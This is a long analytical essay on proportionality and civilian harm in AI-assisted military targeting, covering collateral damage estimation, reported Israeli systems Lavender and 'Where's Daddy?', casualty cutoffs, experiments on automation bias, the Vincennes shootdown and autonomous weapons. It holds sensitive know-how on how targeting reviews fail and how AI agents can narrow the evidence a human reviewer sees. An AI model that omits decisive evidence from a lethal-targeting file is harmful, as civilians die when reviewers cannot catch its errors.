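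Analysts who have current observations of a building may use them instead of the table, but the refined estimate is valid only while they keep watching. The method does not account for weapons that malfunction, secondary explosions from stored ammunition, or passers-by nobody could predict. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore tell analysts never to present the result as a precise "casualty count".

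The estimate also depends on the target being correctly identified. According to a footnote in the same document, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. The casualty worksheet lists neighbouring buildings and targets with a partly civilian use, so a building that staff have classed as purely military normally adds no civilians to the estimate. If analysts ran this calculation for the school in Minab while the database listed it as a naval facility, the estimate would not have included the pupils.

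### What staff can calculate and what the commander must evaluate

French joint doctrine calls the estimate "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework" (CICDE (2014)). The American instruction likewise treats it as one input alongside the law, the operation's objectives and the risk to friendly forces.

Analysts can test much of an estimate of civilian harm against reality. Engineers detonate weapons on ranges and measure the fragments, surveillance crews count the people who enter a house, and investigators can later compare the forecast with the number of dead. Defense Daily quotes an argument for testing estimates systematically, because American estimates may be consistently too high in some situations and too low in others. If they are too high, commanders forgo attacks because they overestimate the danger to civilians. The Pentagon answered that its process is rigorous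 and that it already uses analysis of past strikes to update its method.

Nobody can test a forecast of military advantage in the same way. David Deptula, a retired American general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, says restrictive rules once made the United States pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. He asks how many people died as a result, but any answer depends on how the Taliban would have fought without Omar. Software can calculate how many launchers a strike would destroy, or how central a man is to a network of phone calls, but estimating military advantage from either figure requires assumptions that no later observation can confirm.

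Even a commander who knew the exact harm and advantage of a strike would have to decide whether five dead neighbours are excessive for one dead mortar crewman. In 2000 a committee reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN tribunal's prosecutor doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would assign the same relative values to civilian losses and military advantage. It proposed asking what a "reasonable military commander" would decide. That standard rules out extreme answers, but competent people still disagree over a wide range of others.

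### Civilian deaths permitted in advance in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative Lavender marked. Dawn reported this claim in *Israeli officers say AI permitted killing 15-20 civilians* (2024). The officers said the army had previously authorised no civilian deaths in attacks on low-ranking militants. They said it now sometimes authorised more than 100 when the target was a battalion or brigade commander.

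The officer identified as B. said that the limit on civilian deaths for each junior man targeted was 15 in the first week, dropped to five, and then rose again. When it was five, he said, his unit could not bomb a house if the whole family was home. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports a rise from one civilian to 15 per "high-level" operative. That article summarises other reporting and may have merged an old limit for senior figures with a new one for junior men. The distinction matters because 15 civilian deaths are much harder to justify for a junior man than for a senior one.

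Other reporting also supports the claim by +972's sources. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. The army acknowledged to the newspaper that it had changed its rules after the Hamas attack, but said its methods remained lawful.

A limit on civilian deaths protects people only if they are counted correctly. One of +972's sources said software estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number who lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents thought to have left. If half were thought to have left, a house with ten residents counted as five people. The army did not watch the house to check the estimate, though it had done so in earlier operations. In its summary of the investigation, the Palestinian news site IMEMC lists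 this miscounting as a separate step leading to the deaths of families.

This calculation can mislead because families tend to leave together. If half the households in a neighbourhood have gone, a ten-person house probably holds either ten people or nobody. The software would estimate five, so under a limit of five it would pass every such house, including those with ten people inside. Its estimates could be wrong for nearly every house even if they added up to the correct total for the neighbourhood.

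The army also tracked mobile phones to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza. A senior military source told journalists that an algorithm rated the number of civilians remaining as green, yellow or red, and that the measurement was very accurate. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) warns that such estimates may wrongly show few civilians. Small children do not carry phones, and phones drop off the network when the power fails, so a neighbourhood in a besieged city may have few active phones but many people.

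The army replies that it "carries out strikes in accordance with the rules of proportionality" (IDF). In a fuller statement, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (The Guardian, 2024), it says its procedures require assessing expected advantage and collateral damage individually for each target, not categorically. It also says commanders must judge proportionality on the information they have before a strike, not on the results. The army is right about the law on this last point, so a high death toll alone does not prove that a strike was disproportionate. But its claim of individual assessment contradicts the officers, who described fixed numbers for whole classes of men. The dated orders and the estimate attached to each strike would show which account is right.

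### "Where's Daddy?"

The number of bystanders also depends on where and when an army attacks. Human Rights Watch says the program "Where's Daddy?" purports to determine when a target is in a particular place so that forces can attack him there. Officers who spoke to +972 said the place was usually his home. They entered names from the list of suspects, and the program alerted them when one of the men came back. Yuval Abraham, who reported the story, told Democracy Now! that the army combined this tracking with an "extremely permissive" bombing policy, and that the strikes wiped out whole families.

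The American method uses time of day to reduce harm. If a night attack would exceed the permitted number of casualties and a day attack would not, analysts mark the target "Day attack only". Timing attacks with "Where's Daddy?" reportedly increased harm, because the hours when a man is most reliably at home are also when his wife and children are there.

An Israeli commander could answer that home is the only place where the army can be sure of finding a fighter, who may spend the rest of his day in a tunnel where nobody can find or reach him. If so, the attack may still be lawful, but the duty of precautions requires somebody to have considered the alternatives for that man. An officer told +972 that the army bombed suspects at home "as a first option", because it was easier. The army "outright rejects" having had any policy of killing people at home by the tens of thousands, according to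 an article archived in the AI Incident Database. That denial does not cover how often the army chose to strike a suspect at home when it could have struck him elsewhere.

The alert did not guarantee that the target would still be there when the bomb fell. Hours could pass in between, and officers did not always check again. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reprinted one source's recollection of many attacks on houses whose intended target was out. Those attacks killed families and brought no military advantage.

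### How a fixed limit replaces the weighing

American forces have used similar limits under the name "non-combatant casualty cut-off value". According to the political scientist Neta Crawford (2016), the value was 30 after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the defense secretary or the president had to authorise any airstrike that planners expected to kill that many civilians. Military Times reported in *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) that the Pentagon loosened its limits as it stepped up the war against Islamic State.

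In principle, such a value only determines who may approve a strike. A colonel can approve a strike below it and must ask his superiors about one above it, but either way, somebody must still judge whether the harm is excessive. NATO's doctrine makes this explicit, as the first section described. In practice, a busy officer can easily stop asking whether 14 deaths are too many for this man and check only that 14 is less than 15. He then approves the strike without weighing the harm against the military advantage. Perhaps the only person who has weighed them is the senior officer who chose the number, and he did so without knowing about this man or this house.

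The American labels make this mistake easier. At the fifth level, an estimate at or below the cutoff counts as "low". With a cutoff of 15, a strike expected to cause 14 casualties is low-risk. If headquarters reduces the cutoff to five, the same strike becomes high-risk, although the expected harm is the same. According to B., this happened in Gaza, where a family's safety depended on the limit in force that week. Changes in military advantage might justify some movement in the limit, since a commander could argue that killing a junior fighter was more useful in the first days of a war than a month later. But it would be surprising if the military value of killing thousands of different men rose and fell together.

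The Pentagon removed the numerical cutoff from its doctrine in 2018, and some defenders of civilians regretted it. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that without such a number "you don't have the forcing mechanism" for a conversation about acceptable casualties. She has a point, because an upper limit stops a reckless commander's worst decisions and gives investigators something to check. But it does harm when officers treat it as an allowance, and investigators can use the records to tell whether they did. If officers weighed each case, they will have refused some strikes well below the limit because the target was unimportant, and accepted more harm when the target was more valuable. If every strike under the limit went ahead, officers probably relied on the number instead of weighing each case.

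### A worked example with an uncertain target

Doubt about whether the target is a fighter raises the expected civilian harm and lowers the expected military advantage. In the example of the invented house, suppose that an attack at night would kill the target and five bystanders, and that intelligence gives a probability of 0.9 that the target is a fighter. If he is not, he is a sixth civilian, so the expected number of civilian deaths is 5 + 0.1, or 5.1. The attack brings a military advantage only if he is a fighter, so if killing a fighter counts as one unit of advantage, the expected advantage is 0.9. Dividing 5.1 by 0.9 gives 5.7 expected civilian deaths per unit of advantage. With a probability of 0.7, the figure is 5.3 ÷ 0.7, or 7.6.

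The target may also have left home. If the probability that he is a fighter is 0.9 and the probability that he is still at home is 0.75, the expected military advantage falls to 0.675 of what it would be if both were certain.

| | Expected civilian deaths | Expected advantage | Deaths per unit of advantage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Certainly a fighter, certainly home | 5.0 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 a fighter, certainly home | 5.1 | 0.90 | 5.7 |
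| 0.7 a fighter, certainly home | 5.3 | 0.70 | 7.6 |
| 0.9 a fighter, 0.75 home | 5.1 | 0.675 | 7.5 |

No treaty or court has fixed the number of civilian deaths that a fighter is "worth", and the unit of advantage in the table is invented, but the arithmetic shows what a fixed limit leaves out. All four strikes have five bystanders and would pass a limit of 15, but for each unit of expected advantage, the last two would kill about 50% more civilians than the first. An officer who knew about Lavender's reported error rate, or that the alert was six hours old, had a reason to accept fewer bystander deaths. The officers do not mention any such adjustment in their accounts.

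The calculation can also mislead an attacker who has not first satisfied the rule of distinction. If the target were a very senior commander, worth 50 units, a 0.2 probability that he was the man in the house would still give an expected advantage of 10 units, and the ratio would look excellent. But if the evidence does not justify treating the man as a fighter, forces may not attack him, however large the potential gain.

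### Could software do the weighing?

The American military lawyer Michael Schmitt made the best-known case for giving software a large role in his 2013 paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. He noted that militaries already estimate collateral damage by a fixed procedure, which a machine could follow. People could then set a conservative maximum of civilian harm for each kind of target and program the system not to exceed it. He thought software might in theory also adjust a target's value to the circumstances, though this would be much harder.

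People also make these judgments badly. They get tired and angry, and two officers with the same file may reach opposite conclusions. One of +972's sources thought the army's casualty policy had an element of revenge. A program could at least flag that a commander who refused to risk two civilian deaths to destroy a rocket launcher last month is now accepting twelve, and prompt him to explain. This would be valuable and would leave the decision with him.

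Opponents argue that this is a different kind of judgment. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes it as qualitative and dependent on context, and objects to replacing it with statistical inference. It also warns that decision-makers who cannot inspect how the software produced its figures are applying the law to an account of the situation that they cannot test. Dorsey and Bo raise similar concerns about how Israel's reported systems affect distinction and proportionality.

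Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a case from 2010 in which Houston Cantwell, an American pilot, was escorting an Army convoy in Afghanistan when it came under fire from four directions in a town. He could lawfully have bombed the buildings the fire was coming from. He and his wingman held back because the fire did not seem to be hitting anyone, the bombs would have destroyed neighbouring houses, and more suitable help was near. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. A program could have reached the same decision if its designers had built it to check whether enemy fire was effective and what other aircraft were on the way, but Cantwell worked out for himself that those facts mattered.

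A programmer could easily write a table that allows two civilian deaths for a launcher and ten for a brigade commander, so Schmitt's opponents go too far if they mean that a computer could never produce an answer. But the values in the table are moral and military judgments that people made in advance about categories of target, and the software only applies them. A model that learned the values from past decisions would still be applying people's earlier judgments. If it were trained on the first weeks in Gaza, as +972's sources describe them, it would routinely allow 15 civilian deaths for a junior militant. It would be better for software to estimate the harm and check for inconsistency, and for a named commander to decide what the target is worth today and whether the harm is excessive.

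That commander needs time. Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces that choose a faster method of attack cannot then use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. This seems right when the attacker controls the schedule, as when the target is a man asleep at home, but it is less persuasive when rockets are already landing.

### Tools that detect civilians

Software may improve estimates of civilian harm. Palantir has demonstrated a function called the Collateral Concern Check Framework, which searches a set radius around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, homes and other places where civilians might be. The search always includes the military's no-strike list, and users can add other sources, such as phone locations or recent photographs from aid organisations. Palantir's targeting application can also look for people passing through the area, whom the standard American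 method leaves out, and an officer can confirm or reject each detection.

Reports from aid workers come as documents, videos and social media posts, and staff preparing many targets cannot read them all. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, thinks AI could help militaries improve their record on civilian harm. She also suggests using it to model how bombs would damage water or power systems and how local building materials would behave.

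The published evidence that these tools save lives is weak, consisting mainly of demonstrations by the company that sells them, without measured error rates. The customer chooses the search radius, the data and the number of checks, so a command under time pressure could run one narrow search and record that it had checked.

A failure to detect anyone is also weaker evidence that a house is empty than it looks. Suppose that half the houses in a district are occupied, and that the software detects the occupants of 80% of those and never reports people in an empty house. Of every 100 houses, it would miss the people in 10 and correctly show 50 as empty, so one in six of the houses that appeared empty would have people inside. If commanders used the tool to approve attacks on more houses, it could increase civilian deaths even though each estimate was better than before.

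How commanders use the tool therefore matters as much as its accuracy. Deptula welcomes such software but says that policy, not missing information, limited strikes in Afghanistan. He recalls planners telling him that approving a target in Syria in 2015 could take over 45 days. Better data could shorten that delay without adding risk. He also expects a war with China to involve thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. He would not use these tools to choose them, partly because he thinks the main targets would be far from civilians. Spink sees a conflict between speed and a thorough study of who lives near a target. According to RUSI, the evidence suggests that the army used AI in Gaza more for speed than for accuracy.

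### The cumulative toll

Assessing each strike separately puts no limit on total civilian deaths. At its reported peak, Lavender's list had 37,000 names. Killing the permitted fifteen bystanders for each name would have broken no rule about individual strikes, yet it would have caused 555,000 deaths, equal to about a quarter of Gaza's population. Nobody claims that the army killed close to that number this way, and most strikes would have had fewer bystanders.

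A series of strikes can also be worse overall than each strike looks alone. A neighbourhood can manage without one bakery or one clinic, but not without all of them. Meanwhile, the military advantage may shrink if an armed group replaces its junior fighters as fast as they die. Random mistakes partly cancel out over a thousand strikes, but consistent ones add up, as when a program counts only five people in every ten-person household.

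Lawyers disagree about whether the total civilian harm from a series of attacks matters legally. The treaty rule applies to "an attack". In the *Kupreškić* judgment of 2000, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia suggested that repeated attacks, each in a grey area, might together be unlawful. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing replied that lawful attacks do not become a crime merely because there are many of them. Britain and several other states have declared that they assess military advantage from an attack considered as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. A state that counts the advantage of a whole operation would be inconsistent if it counted civilian deaths only strike by strike.

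Armies can set a cumulative limit on the number of civilians their strikes endanger. According to The New York Times, an Israeli order of 8 October 2023 allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Twenty-five strikes that each endangered 20 civilians would have reached that limit. The newspaper reported that the army lifted the daily limit two days later.

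## How people respond to a machine's recommendation

Targeting software makes mistakes, and armed forces rely on people to reject them. To do that, a reviewer has to notice that a recommendation is wrong, trust their own judgment over it, and turn it down. Psychologists have long studied how well people do this in cockpits and hospitals. Research on military tasks is newer and there is much less of it, and its results seem at first to contradict each other.

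*Automation bias* means following a machine's advice when available evidence shows it to be wrong, and *algorithm aversion* means rejecting the advice when it is right. Automation bias also includes failing to act because the machine gave no warning. The staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence before the Minab strike may have made that error. The experiments below mostly study people who act on bad advice.

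### Identifying aircraft

In the largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback and no time limit. Then they identified ten more aircraft, with some features partly or wholly hidden and 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

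After most answers, a supposed team member gave an opinion. The researchers randomly varied whether the team member was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its opinion was right. Participants could then change their answer, and did so in 23% of the trials with advice. They switched more often for a human than for an algorithm when the adviser was well tested, but less often when it was still in training, and they had no general preference for machines.

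Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on how much participants already knew about AI. People with the least background in it had a 20% chance of changing their answer on an algorithm's advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. The researchers attribute this pattern to overconfidence among people who know enough to trust AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

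The right-hand end of the curve depends on few people, since only 25 of some 9,000 respondents answered both questions about AI correctly. Switching answers is also a poor measure of bias, because it includes people who correctly abandoned a wrong answer. The average participant identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, and guessing would have averaged 2.5. Someone who can barely do a task has good reason to rely on a well-tested algorithm, even if its advice later proves wrong.

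Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. For comparison they took 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The cadets changed their answers in 14% of trials with advice and the public in 23%. (The paper also gives rates of 6.5% and 11.6%, without stating what they are a share of.)

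The researchers measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of these trials, and members of the public did so in 9.0%. Those percentages appear to include trials in which the algorithm was right and so could not have misled anyone. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model estimates rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

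Even 8.3% understates how often cadets would accept a wrong recommendation, because it leaves out cases in which the cadet had already made the same mistake as the machine. In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If each group was just as accurate in the easier rounds, cadets would have agreed with about 31% of the wrong advice (23% because they were already wrong and 8% because the algorithm persuaded them), and the public with about 66%. These rough estimates suggest that skill at the task matters at least as much as resistance to persuasion.

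West Point's training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that it does. The gap persisted when they adjusted for practice scores, AI background and trust in AI. However, five practice rounds measure skill only crudely, the two surveys were three years apart, and the cadets' result rests on 20 instances of following bad advice.

Their figures for algorithm aversion are less reliable. They report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was far more common than bias. But the cadets' figure is based on 516 trials, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they would have received any advice from an algorithm, right or wrong. About half of that advice should have been right, so 229 rejections (44.4% of 516) would mean that cadets turned down right advice nearly nine times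 in ten. More probably, the count includes cadets who already had the right answer, got the same answer from the algorithm and kept it, which is not aversion.

Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying on the description is sensible if it is true, but the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other. An officer who relies on such a description depends on whoever tested the software, and on whether the test conditions were like the present ones.

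### Simulated drone strikes

People deferred to a machine much more in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The participants were 135 undergraduates in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

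The robot warned participants that it could be wrong. Its advice was random, and it disagreed with them half the time. When it disagreed, the students changed their identification in 58.3% of cases and the online group in 67.3%. The students' accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. The online group's fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants changed their answer in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and in 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that displayed its answer in a text box, which is closer to what a targeting officer sees. Uncertainty mattered more. Students who kept their answer had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it. Participants were also somewhat less willing to change an answer of "civilian" than an answer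 of "enemy".

These rates are far higher than the 23% in the aircraft survey partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, while Horowitz and Kahn counted all advice. Right and wrong advice was assigned at random in the aircraft survey, so the adviser should have disagreed with people about half the time. If people rarely switched when the adviser agreed with them, they switched in roughly 46% of disagreements, and the cadets in 28%. The remaining difference makes sense because participants in the drone task could not look at the symbol again, whereas cadets in the easier rounds could compare the wing with the guide.

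Holbrook and colleagues note that their task did not resemble military targeting and was not particularly stressful. Participants were also never told whether they had been right, so they could not learn that the robot was useless. This lack of feedback is artificial, but somewhat like conditions in a targeting cell, whose staff may never find out whom a strike killed.

### Experiments with military personnel

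Soldiers may be more suspicious of software than students are. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel that used a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the software's output reduced the aversion.

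In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), one of the researchers describes what appears to be the same study. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The researcher complains that people repeat claims about automation bias in targeting without empirical evidence.

This is the most relevant experiment so far, and it counts against the idea that soldiers approve every target a machine recommends. But approving fewer of a machine's targets is a mistake only if the machine is at least as reliable as the officers; otherwise it is good judgment. Similarly, explanations help if they lead people to accept more good recommendations, but not if they also make bad ones more convincing.

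The result also does not refute the disputed accounts of 20-second checks in Gaza. Someone in an experiment decides alone whether to trust a system. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said the army had authorised them to adopt lists produced by an AI system, and that their superiors demanded more targets. Under those conditions, even an officer who doubts the system may approve a name. Kahn and colleagues make the related point that procedures can require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault lies with the command.

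Distrust of machines in principle may also do little to limit their influence. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then faced a hypothetical choice between sacrificing soldiers and sacrificing civilians. The adviser recommended sacrificing all the civilians, the option with the fewest total deaths. Thirty cadets changed their answer, 49% of those with the robot and 48% of those with the human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed again.

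Some cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, yet the cadets as a group changed their answers as much after the robot's advice as after the human's. The study had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some of the changes may have come from thinking again. Still, if an adviser can change how half its audience values civilian lives, it could affect judgments about proportionality as well as the identification of targets.

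### What these tasks leave out

In the aircraft and drone experiments, participants committed to an answer before they saw the machine's. Someone using Maven sees the photograph with a yellow box already around the supposed launcher. Many real reviewers therefore never form an independent first judgment, as the participants did, and the experiments may underestimate how much a recommendation influences them.

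Bad advice was also far more common than it would be in a system an army chose to field. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Improving the software can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch, because a reviewer who has approved 200 correct targets in a row has less reason to expect that the next one is wrong.

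The cadets' survey, which took a median of 12 minutes, also cannot reproduce the fatigue of a month of night shifts. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested people searching for undersea threats with software that marked possible targets. Even when alert, they did no better with the software than without it. When tired, they detected threats about as well as when alert but were more confident in their false alarms. That added confidence is dangerous in someone who must decide whether to ask for a second look.

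No experiment can ethically reproduce fear for one's own unit or the pressure of a commander waiting for an answer. Those pressures could push a reviewer towards accepting or rejecting a recommendation, so acceptance rates in the laboratory are a poor forecast of rates in combat. They are more useful for comparing conditions, for example to test whether people catch more errors when they can check the evidence themselves.

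### The Vincennes

People under pressure can also disregard correct data from a machine. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard, after its crew mistook the Airbus for an attacking F-14 fighter. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of harm from rejecting a machine's output. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification.

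The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of that account. The ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told the captain it was descending towards them. Fogarty thought stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major role.

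Aegis gave the crew the airliner's altitude, speed and transponder signals, but they had to identify the aircraft themselves. One operator was misled into reporting a military code, probably because his equipment was still picking up another aircraft at the airport the flight had left. The large screens in the command centre did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it from smaller displays.

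The *Vincennes* is best read as a case of people misreading accurate data after they had decided what they were looking at. It is a weak example of algorithm aversion because the crew had no recommendation to reject. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and only about seven minutes passed between the airliner's take-off and its destruction. A program that displayed "probably a commercial flight, climbing" might have saved the airliner. Patriot crews made the opposite error in 2003, when they trusted a system that had misidentified friendly aircraft.

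### What independent evidence is worth

The crew of the *Vincennes* had the right data and misread it. Many targeting staff instead see only evidence that comes from the software they are supposed to check. An invented example shows how much that can matter. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. One reviewer has independent evidence, such as a recent photograph or a source the software did not use. She catches 60 of the wrong recommendations but also rejects 5% of the right ones. Another reviewer, who sees only the software's evidence, catches 10 of the wrong recommendations and rejects 1% of the right ones.

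| | No review | Machine's evidence only | Independent evidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 0 | 9 | 45 |
| Recommendations approved | 1,000 | 981 | 895 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 100 | 90 | 40 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 10.0% | 9.2% | 4.5% |

The reviewer who sees only the machine's evidence lowers the error rate from 10% to 9.2%. A force that employed him could truthfully say that a human had approved every target, but his review would give almost no protection. The reviewer who has independent evidence lowers the rate to 4.5%. She also rejects 36 more valid targets than he does, and if those are mobile launchers, some will fire before anyone finds them again. But she prevents 50 more attacks on the wrong person or building.

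These reviewers differ in their approvals, so examining only their rejections would not reveal the difference. He is right in 10 of his 19 rejections and she in 60 of her 105, slightly more than half in each case. To find out how good a review is, somebody has to investigate a sample of the approved targets.

Adding another reviewer helps only if that person can catch mistakes the others missed. Suppose a second analyst has another source, and also catches 60% of the errors that reach her and rejects 5% of the sound targets. She would leave 16 wrong targets among about 828 approvals, or 1.9%. An analyst who reread the same file would probably miss most of the errors her colleague had missed. Several signatures on a target may therefore amount to one check. An official who lists the analysts, lawyers and commanders who approved a target should be able to say what each consulted.

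The catch rates in the example are assumptions. No published experiment has measured them on real target files, though an army could do so by slipping known errors into the files its reviewers check.

### When software selects the evidence

In the example, the reviewer who caught only 10 errors may have been perfectly diligent. Suppose the army's records contain evidence against 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations, but the software includes that evidence in the reviewer's file for only 10 of them. Even the most careful reviewer would then catch only 10. Automation bias cannot explain why he missed the other 50, because he did not ignore any evidence he was given.

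An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) makes a similar distinction. In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. The essay is about a different problem, in which the software narrows the options before the commander knows there is a decision to make, so the alternatives never appear on the screen. On this argument, final approval means little, because the reviewer can choose only from the options that remain. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that software which only advises can introduce errors and bias into lethal decisions, and that it has escaped much of the scrutiny given to autonomous weapons.

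The argument is strongest for language-model agents, which are programs that carry out a task in several steps, using the output of a model like Claude at each step to determine what to do next. Suppose an officer asks an agent for a file on a suspected weapons store. The agent runs a dozen searches, retrieves 40 reports and drafts two pages that cite six of them. A report it left out mentions that a bakery moved into the building last spring. The officer checks all six citations and finds them accurate, but this check doesn't bring up the omitted report.

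The officer could at least look at the building under a yellow box on a photograph. To check the summary for omissions, he would have to repeat the search that the agent was supposed to save him. He could ask the agent whether there was any sign of civilian use, but its reply might rest on the same incomplete search. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors now often look plausible. The danger would be greater if the agent also drafted the legal case for the strike, as Military Times reported of Claude.

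None of the experiments described here tests this situation, so the claim that agents make approval meaningless is still an inference. The same argument applies to people, since junior officers have always decided what goes into a commander's briefing. A tired analyst might have read ten of the 40 reports and missed the bakery too, and an agent that reads everything could produce a fuller file. But analysts tend to overlook different things, and a commander can question them about what they left out. If every file comes from the same model, a flaw in how it searches can recur in thousands of them.

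### Can training and design calibrate trust?

People who are more optimistic about human review say the user is what needs improving. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* calls it a myth that the main risks of military AI lie in the technology. In principle, staff who leave technical detail to software have more time for larger questions, such as compliance with the law. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from Georgetown's CSET, recommends continuous testing, an officer in each unit responsible for AI, and records of system flaws and user mistakes. The records would show reviewers how the software has failed before, which they seldom know.

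In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) put more weight on character and experience. They argue that people with well-trained judgment can use software responsibly without fully understanding it, because they notice things about a situation that nobody could write down as rules. In their example, a system flags a man as a threat, but a person reviewing the video sees that he is unarmed and prevents a tragedy.

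This works because the reviewer can watch the video. If he had received only a score and a paragraph saying that the man was probably armed, he would not have known otherwise, however good his character, though it might have led him to ask for the footage. Wood and Rebera accept that a person in the loop may be unable to intervene because the process is too fast or automation bias has already taken hold.

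The evidence for training is encouraging but limited. The West Point cadets resisted bad advice better than the public did when they could see the aircraft and had a guide. That supports training people to weigh the evidence they have, but it does not show that they would notice evidence missing from a file, which is harder because nothing on the page looks wrong.

Design can do more to reduce overtrust. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a recommendation, or showing it only when they ask, methods that reduced overtrust in a study about planning healthy meals. For target files, a reviewer could first look at the raw imagery and write down what the building appears to be. The software could list the reports it retrieved but did not cite. A separate search could look only for signs that the target is civilian, preferably using different software or a human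 analyst to avoid repeating the same omissions.

Explanations are a less certain remedy for misplaced trust. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that the most effective designs prompt users to verify an output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase that trust. An agent's explanation of why it chose six reports may also be clear and persuasive without mentioning the seventh report it left out.

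All of this takes time, and War on the Rocks argues that institutions decide whether to spend it. Doctrine and the way superiors evaluate staff determine whether staff treat judgment as a duty or as a delay. Searching independently for one hour on each of 1,000 targets a day would take about 84 people working 12-hour shifts. Checking a random tenth would take nine. Most files would not get a second search, but the commander would learn how often the software's evidence omits something that should have stopped an attack.

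## Weapons that choose their target after launch

An autonomous weapon attacks whatever matches its target profile, and nobody can reject the target first, as a reviewer of recommendations could. The profile may consist of characteristics such as heat, movement, shape or speed, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026). The person who launches the weapon may not know which object it will hit, or exactly when and where.

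People must therefore make their judgments before launch, when they limit the type of target, the area, the duration and the conditions of use. They must apply distinction and proportionality to every attack that those limits allow, including attacks they did not foresee.

The choice of area can matter more than the quality of the software. Suppose a drone flies along a road and attacks the first vehicle it classifies as a military truck. It recognises 80% of military trucks and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for them.

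| Military trucks as a share of traffic | Chance that the vehicle attacked is civilian |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 71% |

A commander who knows that almost nobody except the enemy army uses a road before dawn could reasonably limit a drone attack to those hours. But if refugees take the road that morning, the same drone with the same software would mainly endanger them. This becomes more likely the longer the drone searches, because the commander's information gets older.

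### Defence against incoming missiles

Early on, armed forces automated the decision to fire in situations where people were too slow to make it. ARI, an American policy group, notes that the Phalanx guns and Aegis systems on warships and the Army's Patriot can engage targets without a person ordering each shot, and that such weapons are decades old. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of experience with air-defence systems, much of it as an Army psychologist. He says ballistic missiles leave too little time for people to take part directly, so crews set the Patriot to automatic mode, in which it fires at the missiles unless an operator stops it.

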